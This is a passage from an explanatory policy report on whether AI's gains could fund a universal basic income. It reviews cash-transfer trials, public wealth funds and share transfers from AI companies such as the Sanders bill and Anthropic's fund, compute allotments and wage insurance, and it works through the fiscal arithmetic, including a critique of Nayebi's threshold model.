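Vivalt and colleagues also looked for benefits that might make up for the lost earnings, since extra money could let people hold out for a better job, study or start a business. Spells without work lengthened by 0.8 months from a base of 7.8, but the jobs people found were no better. The researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients showed more interest in running a business but were not measurably more likely to start one. Education did not increase significantly overall, though younger participants may have studied a little more. Recipients spent most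 of the time they gained on leisure, not on childcare or looking for work.

The German trial found no reduction in work. Recipients continued to work about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group. The trial had only 122 recipients, too few to establish whether its apparent conflict with the American result is real. If weekly hours vary by about 12 from person to person, a simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of roughly two hours either way. The German participants also lived alone, while much of the American effect came from participants' partners.

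Finland's recipients worked about as much as the comparison group in the first year, even though they stood to gain much more financially from taking a job. In the second year they worked about six days more, but by then the government had tightened the rules for people on ordinary unemployment benefit, and researchers could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the basic income. The results count against the view that benefit rules are the main thing keeping unemployed people out of work, and they give no support to the fear that unconditional money makes people stop looking.

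In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave cash to whole villages. After about two years, adults who received money were working as many hours as those in other villages, but had shifted from wage work towards running their own small businesses. People who got a lump sum did better on most economic measures than people who got the same amount in monthly payments over two years. People promised 12 years of payments also did better than the two-year group, although they had received no more money by then. Many of them pooled their payments in savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the pot, so they received lump sums too.

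Alaska's dividend is the only one of these payments that is both universal and permanent. In 2022 the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They explain this by arguing that residents spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and that this offsets any tendency of individuals to work less. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across two large cities cannot produce that offset.

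Differences in the size and duration of payments probably explain much of the disagreement between American studies. Vivalt and colleagues list several smaller studies. A scheme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year and found no significant effect on employment. Baby's First Years gave new mothers $333 a month and also found no significant effect. The Compton Pledge in California paid an average of $450 a month for two years and found that recipients' other income fell moderately.

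The United States also tested negative income taxes in four experiments between 1968 and 1982. Husbands cut their hours by a few per cent, and wives and single mothers cut theirs by more. Some families also underreported their income, which raises payments under a negative income tax but not under a UBI.

AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) states the usual objection in its title. The best American evidence partly supports it, since recipients worked less and didn't use the time to improve their prospects. But a 5–6% reduction in hours and earnings is far from a mass withdrawal from work. How much the reduction matters also depends on the labour market. When employers are short of staff, it means lost production, but if AI had left too few jobs to go round, people who chose to work less would be leaving some for others.

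### Spending, health and wellbeing

American recipients spent almost all the money as they received it, mostly on everyday goods and services. German recipients, who were already better off, saved much of theirs. In Kenya, many people bought livestock or goods to sell in a shop. During the pandemic, Kenyan recipients were 5 to 11 percentage points less likely than other villagers to have gone hungry in the previous month.

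People often hope that cash will improve health, but the American results are discouraging. A companion study of the OpenResearch trial found that stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these gains then faded. Recipients used more medical care, but neither their own reports nor their blood tests showed any improvement in physical health. Three years may be too short to affect heart disease in a 30-year-old, but it is long enough for sleep or exercise to change, and the researchers found no change in either.

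Life satisfaction in the same trial also rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. Recipients may have got used to the money, or it may have mattered more in the first year, which began in November 2020. Recipients in the German and Finnish trials reported greater life satisfaction and better mental health. The Finns rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. But only 31% of Finnish recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered that survey, and those who did may not have been typical.

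OpenResearch describes the American results more warmly than the academic paper does, emphasising that cash is flexible and that 3,000 participants had 3,000 different stories. The two accounts are compatible, because if one family repairs a car, another moves house and a third takes a holiday, each may be glad of the money while no average changes much. Vivalt and colleagues accept that the main benefits of such a programme would be greater choice and extra consumption. People who think the poor should have those choices can count the trial as a success, but not people who wanted a cure for poverty's other effects.

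### What a trial cannot test

In all these studies, the money came from sources other than the recipients. Donors funded the payments in Kenya, oil revenue funded them in Alaska, and in Finland millions of taxpayers funded payments to 2,000 people. In a national scheme like the one in the household example, a couple earning $60,000 would pay 40% of their wages in tax and get the same amount back. They would be no richer, but they would keep less of each extra dollar they earned. The cash trials don't show how much such couples would cut their hours, because none of the trials imposed a tax to fund the payments.

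The trials were also temporary. Someone who leaves a job for three years has to find another when the money stops, so a permanent payment could reduce work more. The effects on earnings in the American trial grew over time, so three years may not have been long enough to see all of them. But a permanent payment could also have benefits. Kenyans who expected 12 years of payments invested more than those who expected two, and a worker who trusted that the money would last might risk retraining or starting a business. Alaska's dividend is permanent, but in 2019 it came to only about 13% of what the American trial paid in a year.

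The trials differ most from the future that Amodei describes in that recipients could still earn money by working. American recipients could find jobs in a tight labour market, and all the monthly payments were well below a typical full-time wage. The trials therefore show what people do with some extra money when they can also earn a wage. Under lasting job loss, many people would have the payment but no chance to earn, so the question would be whether anyone could live on $1,000 a month, rather than whether it discourages work.

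### Work, meaning and happiness

Money does not settle what people would do all day, and even supporters of cash payments take that problem seriously. Amodei considers meaning, purpose and agency more important than income in the end, but he thinks society has to work them out and policy can mainly give it time to do so. Anthropic's framework says "there is dignity in work" and calls for governments to keep aiming for full employment.

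Cash trials offer little evidence on how people would fare without work, since most participants who wanted a job could have one. Studies of people who already live without work are more informative. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses in countries including China, India and the Gulf states. Life without work goes better when people chose to stop working, when they can find what a job provides besides pay, for instance through volunteering or hobbies, and when their society has a good safety net and doesn't look down on people without jobs.

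By the first of these tests, a worker replaced by AI is closer to an unemployed person than to a lottery winner, even with a generous monthly cheque. That is a reason to prefer measures that let people leave work gradually and by choice, such as early retirement or a shorter week, over layoffs followed by compensation. If job loss became common, people might stop seeing it as a sign of personal failure. Nobody knows how quickly attitudes would change, and the first people to lose their jobs would still face the stigma.

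### Prices

If everyone had another $1,000 a month, sellers might charge more. Musk argues that there will be no inflation because AI and robots will increase the supply of goods by far more than the cheques increase the supply of money. Widerquist, a scholar of basic income, calls this possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. A UBI funded by taxes would add much less to total spending than one funded with new money, because taxpayers would have less to spend.

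The best evidence on prices comes from another GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. In the areas that received the most, the money amounted to about 15% of the local economy, but prices rose by only about 0.1%. Local businesses such as shops and mills had spare capacity, so they could serve more customers without raising prices.

A city's supply of housing cannot expand like that. AI could make legal advice, software and perhaps food much cheaper, while flats near good schools stayed as scarce as before. Even if average prices then fell, as Musk and Altman both expect, the tenant's landlord could still raise her rent and take part of her UBI. The American trial could not have detected this, because only one tenant in several thousand in Dallas and Chicago was receiving the extra $1,000 a month, too few for landlords to notice.

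## Public shareholdings, compute and services instead of cash

A basic income of $1,000 a month stays at $1,000 however rich AI companies become, unless legislators vote to raise it. If people owned part of the companies instead, their income could rise with profits without a vote. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance says President Trump prefers equity to cash payouts.

Taking shares also works when a company has no profits to tax. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, so a profits tax would have raised nothing, yet its shares were worth $852 billion in mid-2026. A government that took some of those shares would immediately own something valuable, but it couldn't spend that value until it sold the shares or OpenAI paid a dividend.

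### What Alaska and Norway did with oil money

Alaska and Norway built public wealth funds from oil revenue, but only Alaska sends people cheques. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. Norway made its first deposit in 1996 and now puts nearly all the state's net oil and gas income into its fund, which holds roughly $2 trillion and invests only abroad.

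Norwegian governments spend the money through the ordinary budget. Under a 2001 rule, they should withdraw no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4% a year until 2017 and at 3% since then. Norwegians get the benefit as public services and lower taxes. Governments of the left and the right have broadly kept to the rule, though they withdraw more in recessions.

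Alaska's constitution protects its fund's capital but not the dividend. The legislature can take about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and that money has to cover both the dividend and much of the state budget. A formula used to set the dividend, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payout. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

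### Two earlier plans for AI

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and higher rates after that, up to 50%. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company with profits of $500 billion would owe about $4 billion. A company would owe almost nothing unless it became more profitable than any company in history, so the clause would do little for the first people to lose their jobs.

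Altman's American Equity Fund, which he proposed in 2021, would have been compulsory. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land, and every adult would receive both shares and money. He estimated that this could reach $13,500 a year per adult within a decade. If the public kept all the shares, the levy would transfer half of each company in about 27 years:

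*share still in other hands after n years = 0.975ⁿ*

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would transfer half of each covered company's shares to a public fund at the start. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which it defines to include data centres, their chips, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold would have included GPT-4 but not Switzerland's Apertus. The wide definition brings in chip designers and cloud companies, which hold most of the value. Sanders's office puts the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and half of OpenAI would have been about 6% of that.

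Each company would issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve everyone else's stake without anyone giving up a share. The government would also get half of each class of shares, including any class that gives founders extra votes.

Sanders's office calls this a "one-time" tax, but the bill applies it again whenever a company issues more shares, even to its own employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it already the government's, and sells new shares to investors for $10 billion. It must also give the government the same number of new shares. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion of it and the government $55 billion. The earlier private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion, so they have in effect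 given the government $5 billion, half of the amount raised. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from two share sales in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026), so under this clause its earlier private owners would have given up about $60 billion.

AI companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate those businesses from AI. Google, for example, could not keep its models and its search advertising under one owner. A company that underpaid the tax would owe shares as if the rate were 60%.

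A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and at most four could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years after leaving. The Senate majority leader would list the candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House would list those for the other three, so a party that led both chambers would choose all the candidates.

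Half the votes would be enough to block most decisions but not always to pass one. Sanders mainly wants the power to block. He said board members could try to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. But a commission that held back a product to save jobs would also reduce the profits that pay the public's dividend.

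The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. For a fund worth $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 per person. Congress would still have to vote to approve the spending, as Alaska's legislature does.

The source of the cash is less clear. Sanders told reporters it would come from company dividends, but conceded that many AI companies make no profit. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, although the bill's wording only rules out payouts that require a sale. If the fund never sold, its companies would have to pay dividends of 5% of their market value every year to cover the full amount, while large American companies pay little more than 1% on average.

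Sanders's office says that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund for bailouts. But if the fund's value halved, the yearly payout would halve too, and households that had come to rely on it would bear that loss.

Companies or their shareholders could also challenge the bill, now numbered S. 4825, on constitutional grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

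### Smaller stakes and gifts of shares

OpenAI has proposed a much smaller transfer. The public wealth fund in its April 2026 policy paper would give every citizen, including those with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth more than $40 billion. According to The Decoder, all the leading American developers would put the same proportion into a shared fund modelled on Alaska's. In July, after more than a year, the talks were still "conceptual", and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

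Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that such a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Some investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt.

Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". His officials had discussed doing this by putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children, or through a sovereign wealth fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Trump had already ordered plans for a national fund in February 2025, and his administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The best known is a 9.9% stake in Intel, whose shares rose nearly 400% in the ten months after the deal. Lawfare calls the Intel deal a marked shift, because for decades the federal government had supported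 industry with grants and tax incentives but generally avoided ownership. By July the White House had published no details of a plan for AI companies.

The firmest commitments since then have come from companies and their owners. On 30 September the Treasury changed its rules to let people donate shares to Trump Accounts through a charity (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). Shotwell, SpaceX's president, pledged 2 million of her own shares. Musk then promised one SpaceX share to every American child, and by the end of November he and the company were promising two to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). At October's share price, two shares were worth about $296.

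Children must hold donated shares for at least five years, even if the price collapses. Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, adds that donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their taxable income and avoid capital gains tax on them. Other taxpayers therefore cover part of the gift but have no say in who receives it. Shotwell said she would put slightly more emphasis on children near her home in central Texas, where SpaceX has faced lawsuits and protests.

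Anthropic is keeping control of the shares it is setting aside. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares to a fund for public purposes if stockholders approve. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the $2 trillion valuation that Brady mentions, 5% would be worth $100 billion. The fund might give to charities or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic's leaders will decide what counts as a public benefit.

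| Plan | Size of stake | Who would control the shares | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | A federal commission | In Congress, lapses in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's shared fund | 5% of each leading developer | Undecided | Early talks in July 2026 |
| Trump administration's plan | No figure | Undecided | No details by July 2026 |
| SpaceX and Musk's gift | Two shares per active account | Children, with a parent as custodian | Promised in November 2026 |
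| Anthropic's fund | 5%, possibly rising | Anthropic | Announced in October 2026, needs stockholders' approval |

Britain's government has also become an AI investor, through a £500 million fund it launched in 2026. It wants the fund to support British start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI, not to pay people a dividend.

### Shares that people own themselves

Universal basic capital would put shares in people's own names. The main argument for it is that a government can trim a dividend in one budget but would find it much harder to take shares out of millions of private accounts. Axios reports that Anthropic has backed capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

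Trump Accounts give priority to children instead. The government puts in $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, so a 45-year-old who loses her job to AI in 2027 gets none of this money. The accounts normally invest in funds that track the American stock market. If the $1,000 earned 5% a year after inflation, it would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

The hardest design question is whether to let people sell their shares. If the tenant from earlier examples owned $5,000 of AI shares when her heating failed, selling some would be more sensible than borrowing at a high interest rate. But if most people with little money did the same, ownership would soon be about as unequal as before. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's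 industry.

A ban on selling would prevent that, but the tenant would then receive only dividends, which AI companies may not pay for years. The law could let people sell a few per cent of their holding each year, which would give them a modest income and leave most of the capital in place.

An account also helps only if its owner claims the money. Britain opened Child Trust Funds for children born between 2002 and 2011, and hundreds of thousands of those children have grown up without claiming theirs.

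### A share of the computers

In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate, for example to cancer research. The share's value would depend heavily on how the law defined it.

Suppose each person received a million output tokens a month from GPT-6.2 Astra, which would cost $40 at today's price. If the price fell by 90%, the tenant could write just as many letters as before, but she could sell her allowance for only $4. The law could instead give each person a fixed share of the country's capacity:

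*resale value per person = share given away × price × total capacity ÷ population*

A 90% fall in price would then leave the value unchanged if capacity grew tenfold, but reduce it by 80% if capacity only doubled.

The tenant's letters would use only a tiny part of her allowance, so she would probably sell nearly all of it, and so would most other people. The scheme would then amount to a cash payment that varied with the market price, minus brokers' fees. When chip rents fell in the autumn of 2026, someone paying for food by selling time on those chips would have lost about a quarter of that income within weeks.

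An allotment of compute has an advantage over cash when compute is scarce. When Google limited Meta's use of Gemini, Meta had the money but could not buy as much capacity as it wanted. A legal claim on capacity would protect a school or a clinic in the same position. But a government could reserve capacity for schools and clinics without giving some to every adult.

### Free services

Governments could also use AI's gains to make services free. A free service can help someone with an unusual need much more than dividing the same money equally among everyone would. Suppose one tenant in 20 needs a lawyer in a given year, at a cost of $1,000. Free legal help would cost the government an average of $50 per tenant. If the government gave every tenant $50 instead, each tenant who needed a lawyer would still be $950 short.

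AI might make many services cheaper to provide, including tutoring and basic medical advice, which would weaken the case for subsidising them. A tenant doesn't need help paying for a letter that is already almost free. Public money would help her more if it paid for things that stay expensive, such as a court hearing, a nurse's visit or a flat.

People who don't need a service get nothing from it, and they can't sell their place to someone who does. Politicians also choose which services to fund, whereas people given cash can decide for themselves what to buy. However, a public wealth fund can fund services as easily as cheques. The findings in Sanders's bill cite a Texas fund that distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year.

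| What people get | Can they sell it? | If AI prices collapse |
|---|---|---|
| A dividend from a public wealth fund | They can spend the cash but not sell the shares | It shrinks if AI companies' profits and share prices fall |
| Shares of their own | If the law allows | Their savings shrink if share prices fall |
| A fixed number of tokens | If the law allows | The tokens do the same work but sell for less |
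| A share of computing capacity | If the law allows | The value holds only if capacity grows enough |
| Free services | No | The services stay the same and may cost the state less |

### Helping people stay in work

Wage insurance is meant to keep people earning by paying part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. If someone's pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $7,500 a year for a limited time. A US scheme of this kind paid up to $10,000 over two years to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

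Wage insurance would have suited the American telephone operators who found new jobs at lower pay. It does nothing for people who can't find any job, and it could become expensive if AI permanently lowered wages across whole occupations.

Governments can also pay employers to keep their staff, as Amodei has proposed. But employers also collect the money for jobs they would have kept anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 workers would have laid off five of them, but keeps everyone in return for a credit of $5,000 per worker. The government pays $500,000 to save five jobs, or $100,000 per job. It could pay only firms that show they were about to make cuts, but then firms would have a reason to announce cuts they did not intend to make.

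### How AI shares differ from oil

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that a wealth fund is a poor fit for AI because AI companies are so unlike the oil industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. The state owned the oil before any company pumped it, and a company that disliked the terms could not take the oil elsewhere. An AI company's most valuable assets are researchers, who can resign, and models, which may be out of date within a year.

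Sanders's bill also calls AI a "public resource", because developers trained it on books, songs, computer code and conversations from many generations. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public some share, but it does not help to choose between 5% and 50%. It also raises the question of who counts as the public, since people all over the world wrote the material, but the bill would pay only people in the United States.

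Oil companies pay Norway in cash, which its fund managers invest across thousands of foreign companies. An AI fund would instead start with shares in the AI companies themselves, whose future is uncertain, and selling those shares quickly would push down their price.

### Whether investors would stay

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes Sanders's bill as seizing property and then adding an entirely new system of regulation. Data centres that investors had already paid for would remain after the transfer. The clause on new shares poses the larger economic risk.

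When a half-public company raises $10 billion by selling shares, its earlier private owners lose $5 billion to the government. They gain only if the company turns the $10 billion into something worth more than $20 billion. Spending it on a data centre worth $15 billion would be an excellent investment for an ordinary company, but these owners would reject it. They would probably have the company borrow the money instead, since the government, as half-owner, would bear half the cost of the debt. More borrowing would make the company more likely to fail in a downturn.

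Sanders could reduce the problem by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price. Each sale would lower the government's percentage but not the value of its holding, because the company would have the new money. In oil, Norway's government instead owns direct stakes in many fields and pays its share of the development costs, so private partners still get a full return on what they put in.

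A voluntary 5% transfer by companies would discourage far less investment. Investors would mainly worry that the government might later seek more.

### Owning too much of one industry

A fund of AI shares puts all its money in one industry, which most financial advisers would tell a family not to do with its savings. The industry also has risks of its own. The Congressional Research Service compares today's AI spending with the canal, railway and dot-com booms, in which investors put too much money into technologies that did change the world. Diversifying within the American stock market would not help as much as it once did, because eight large technology companies with significant AI business now make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500.

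For workers, though, AI shares could act as insurance. If AI takes over many jobs and its owners grow rich, the shares rise just as wages fall. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but most people still have their jobs. A broad fund would protect workers less well against losing jobs and wages to AI.

The insurance would fail if AI took jobs without making its developers rich. Competition from open-weight models could cause this, as could utility regulation that held prices to cost. Workers would have lower wages and nearly worthless AI shares, while customers gained from lower prices. This is a good reason to include chip designers and cloud companies in the fund, as Sanders does, and an even better reason to include the banks, manufacturers and other businesses that would save money by using cheap AI.

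### When the regulator owns the company

A government that owns shares in AI companies makes money when they grow, and some safety rules slow their growth. Axios calculates in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. When OpenAI's offer became public in July, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. A government holding 5% of OpenAI would have lost money on paper if a delay had lowered the share price. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may partly want insurance against regulation.

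One reply is that governments already have this conflict of interest. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains when profitable companies grow, yet it still regulates them. A 5% stake would add little to that incentive. But tax revenue comes in gradually and from every industry, while a fall in the value of a government's shares would be visible on the day a regulator announced a new rule. Shares in people's own accounts could make the problem worse, because millions of parents would have a reason to oppose a rule that cut the value of their children's savings.

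Sanders's commission would have the opposite bias in some cases, since its official goals include public safety but not high profits. It would also create a different conflict, because it would appoint directors to the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. American law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing firms. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same instructions. If three developers delayed similar products in the same month, it would be hard to tell whether they had coordinated or their directors had separately reached the same view about safety.

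The government could hold non-voting shares through a separate manager with no power over regulators. That would remove the coordination problem, but also the control over AI companies that Sanders wants most. The Treasury would still gain whenever regulators were lenient. Norway mostly avoids this conflict of interest by investing abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. The United States could not easily do the same, because most of the leading AI companies are American. A smaller country that bought shares in them would have much less influence over their regulation, but it would have to pay the market price.

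## Whether AI could pay for a basic income

Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year. The largest American cash trial paid $1,000 a month. Paying that to every adult in the country, some 270 million people, would cost:

*270 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.24 trillion a year*

At a 5% payout, the basic income would require a fund of about $65 trillion. The $7 trillion estimate from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office is half the current value of the companies the bill covers. Taking the other half too would give the government $14 trillion, less than a quarter of what it would need.

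### The bill compared with AI's income

| Source of money | Amount per year | Compared with the $3.24 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at its late October rate | $81 billion | 2.5% |
| Business spending on AI, as estimated by Menlo Ventures | $177 billion | 5% |
| Payout from Sanders's fund | $350 billion | 11% |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, at its recent quarterly rate | $430 billion | 13% |
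| Federal corporate income tax, fiscal 2025 | $452 billion | 14% |
| All federal revenue, fiscal 2025 | $5.2 trillion | 1.6 times |
| American GDP, late 2024 | $29.35 trillion | 9 times |

The company figures are revenue, not profit, and they overlap because much of what businesses pay Anthropic ends up with the companies that make its chips. The $81 billion figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Dividing that revenue equally among American adults would give each one $25 a month and leave nothing to run the models.

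Anthropic's profits could not pay for anything yet. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. (The 11% margin in its first prospectus was an adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs.)

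Fast growth could change this. If AI companies kept 30% of their revenue as profit, they would need $10.8 trillion in revenue a year to earn $3.24 trillion. That is 133 times Anthropic's present rate, and a company that doubled its revenue every year would get there in about seven years. But the government would have to take all of that profit. At today's 21% corporate tax rate, AI companies would need $51 trillion in annual revenue, well above American GDP.

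The American economy could afford the payment much more easily than the AI industry could. American governments at all levels collect about 25% of GDP in tax. The basic income would cost another 11%, bringing the total to 36%, slightly above the average for rich countries. But most of the money would have to come from people and businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

### What the payment costs after tax

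The burden would be smaller than $3.24 trillion, because many people would pay for their own basic income through taxes. Under the 40% earnings tax in the earlier household example, an adult who earns $30,000 pays back the whole $12,000.

Suppose also that 90 million adults earn nothing, 45 million earn $15,000 and 135 million earn $30,000 or more. These numbers are invented, but about a third of American adults have no earnings in a given year. The adults without earnings keep the full $12,000 each, or $1.08 trillion. The low earners keep $6,000 each, or $270 billion. The net cost is $1.35 trillion, which moves from better-paid people to everyone else. The better-paid half can cover it if they earn $55,000 on average.

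Replacing existing benefits would lower the cost further. Around 65 million adults draw Social Security, most of them more than $1,000 a month. If the basic income replaced the first $1,000, the government would save up to $780 billion a year, and the net cost would fall below $600 billion. But recipients who already get $1,000 or more would gain nothing. Replacing every benefit would save more money but do more harm, since a disabled person may now receive cash, help with rent and medical care worth much more than $12,000 a year.

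The net cost of a basic income funded by taxes on wages rises when AI takes jobs. If half of the 135 million better-paid adults lost their earnings, they would stop paying for the scheme and start drawing from it. The net cost would rise by $810 billion, and the 40% tax would raise about $1.5 trillion less than the payments required.

### Low prices or a dividend

A tax on AI profits could replace taxes on wages only if AI companies make large profits. In Goldstein and Salib's competitive scenario for 2045, AI companies earn $400 billion, which would cover only an eighth of the American basic income even if the government took all of it. Customers would get most of the benefit of AI through low prices.

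A small example shows how much depends on the price. Suppose each unit of AI costs $20 to supply and demand follows a straight line:

*price = 100 − quantity*

A monopolist earns the most by charging $60. It sells 40 units, which cost $20 each to supply, and makes a profit of $1,600. Its customers gain $800, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. If a regulator sets the price at cost, customers buy 80 units and gain $3,200, and the seller makes no profit. The monopoly price therefore destroys $800 of value, because it deters people who would have paid more than the cost but less than $60.

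That loss is a reason to keep prices low, but customers do not share the gains from low prices equally. Suppose a bank accounts for 64% of demand and nine other customers, including the tenant, account for 4% each. The government collects all the revenue above cost and divides it equally among the ten.

| Price | Customers' gain from use | Public revenue | Total | Tenant's gain | Bank's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
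| $20 (cost) | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 | $128 | $2,048 |
| $30 | $2,450 | $700 | $3,150 | $168 | $1,638 |
| $40 | $1,800 | $1,200 | $3,000 | $192 | $1,272 |
| $60 (monopoly) | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $192 | $672 |

In this example, the tenant and anyone else who uses less than two-thirds of the average amount of AI do better with the monopoly price and a dividend than with AI at cost. The bank loses heavily. If it has strong competitors, it would have passed much of its saving from AI at cost on to its customers, so they would bear some of the loss.

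A regulator could reach the $40 price by holding the price before tax to cost and adding a $20 levy on each unit. The tenant would gain exactly as much as under the monopoly, and the bank nearly twice as much. Even a $10 levy would raise 44% of what the monopoly earns while destroying only $50 of value. A modest levy on use is therefore a better compromise than protecting a monopoly in order to tax it.

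The monopoly also does well in the table only because the government takes all of its profit and pays it out as a dividend. At a 21% tax rate, the tenant's gain falls to $66, about half of what she would gain if AI were sold at cost.

Whether a country chooses to price AI at cost or at the monopoly price may depend on where the customers live. If half of them are abroad, people at home gain $1,600 from pricing at cost. At the monopoly price, they gain $400 as customers and their government collects $1,600, for a total of $2,000. The United States could therefore gain from high AI prices that make the world as a whole poorer. Countries that buy American AI would want low prices and their own levy on domestic use.

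### Nayebi's threshold

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation before its profits could fund a basic income. Nayebi deliberately assumes a bad case for workers, in which AI creates no new kinds of job.

Machines do a fixed 42% of the economy's tasks in his model, and people do the rest. The two kinds of task depend on each other, so a huge supply of one is of limited use without more of the other. AI makes the machines' share of the work more productive, which raises the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The government takes part of that income and pays it out:

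*basic income ÷ GDP = public share × (1 − operating costs) × capital income ÷ GDP*

He sets the basic income at 11% of GDP. He uses a public share of 14.5%, from an official estimate of the tax that American companies actually pay, and operating costs of 60%, based on OpenAI's margins. AI passes the threshold around 2028 if its capability doubles every year from 2025, or around 2052 if each doubling takes ten years. Raising the public share to a third lowers the threshold to about three times the capability of earlier automation.

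Competition raises the threshold because it shrinks profits. Nayebi finds that most of the increase happens as the number of companies grows from one to about five, and that adding more after ten makes little difference. He concludes that a small oligopoly would make a basic income easier to fund.

The headline number fails a simple check, however. With a public share of 14.5% and operating costs of 60%, the government keeps 5.8% of capital income. To raise 11% of GDP, capital income would have to be:

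*0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.4) = 1.9, or 190% of GDP*

Capital income can't exceed GDP, so no level of AI capability would be enough at that tax rate. In Nayebi's equations, capital's share of GDP passes 100% before AI reaches his threshold, when it is still less than four times as productive as earlier automation. A public share of one third would make a basic income possible to fund, but capital income would have to be 83% of GDP, or 66% if operating costs were 50% instead of 60%. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that capital income is about a third of GDP today.

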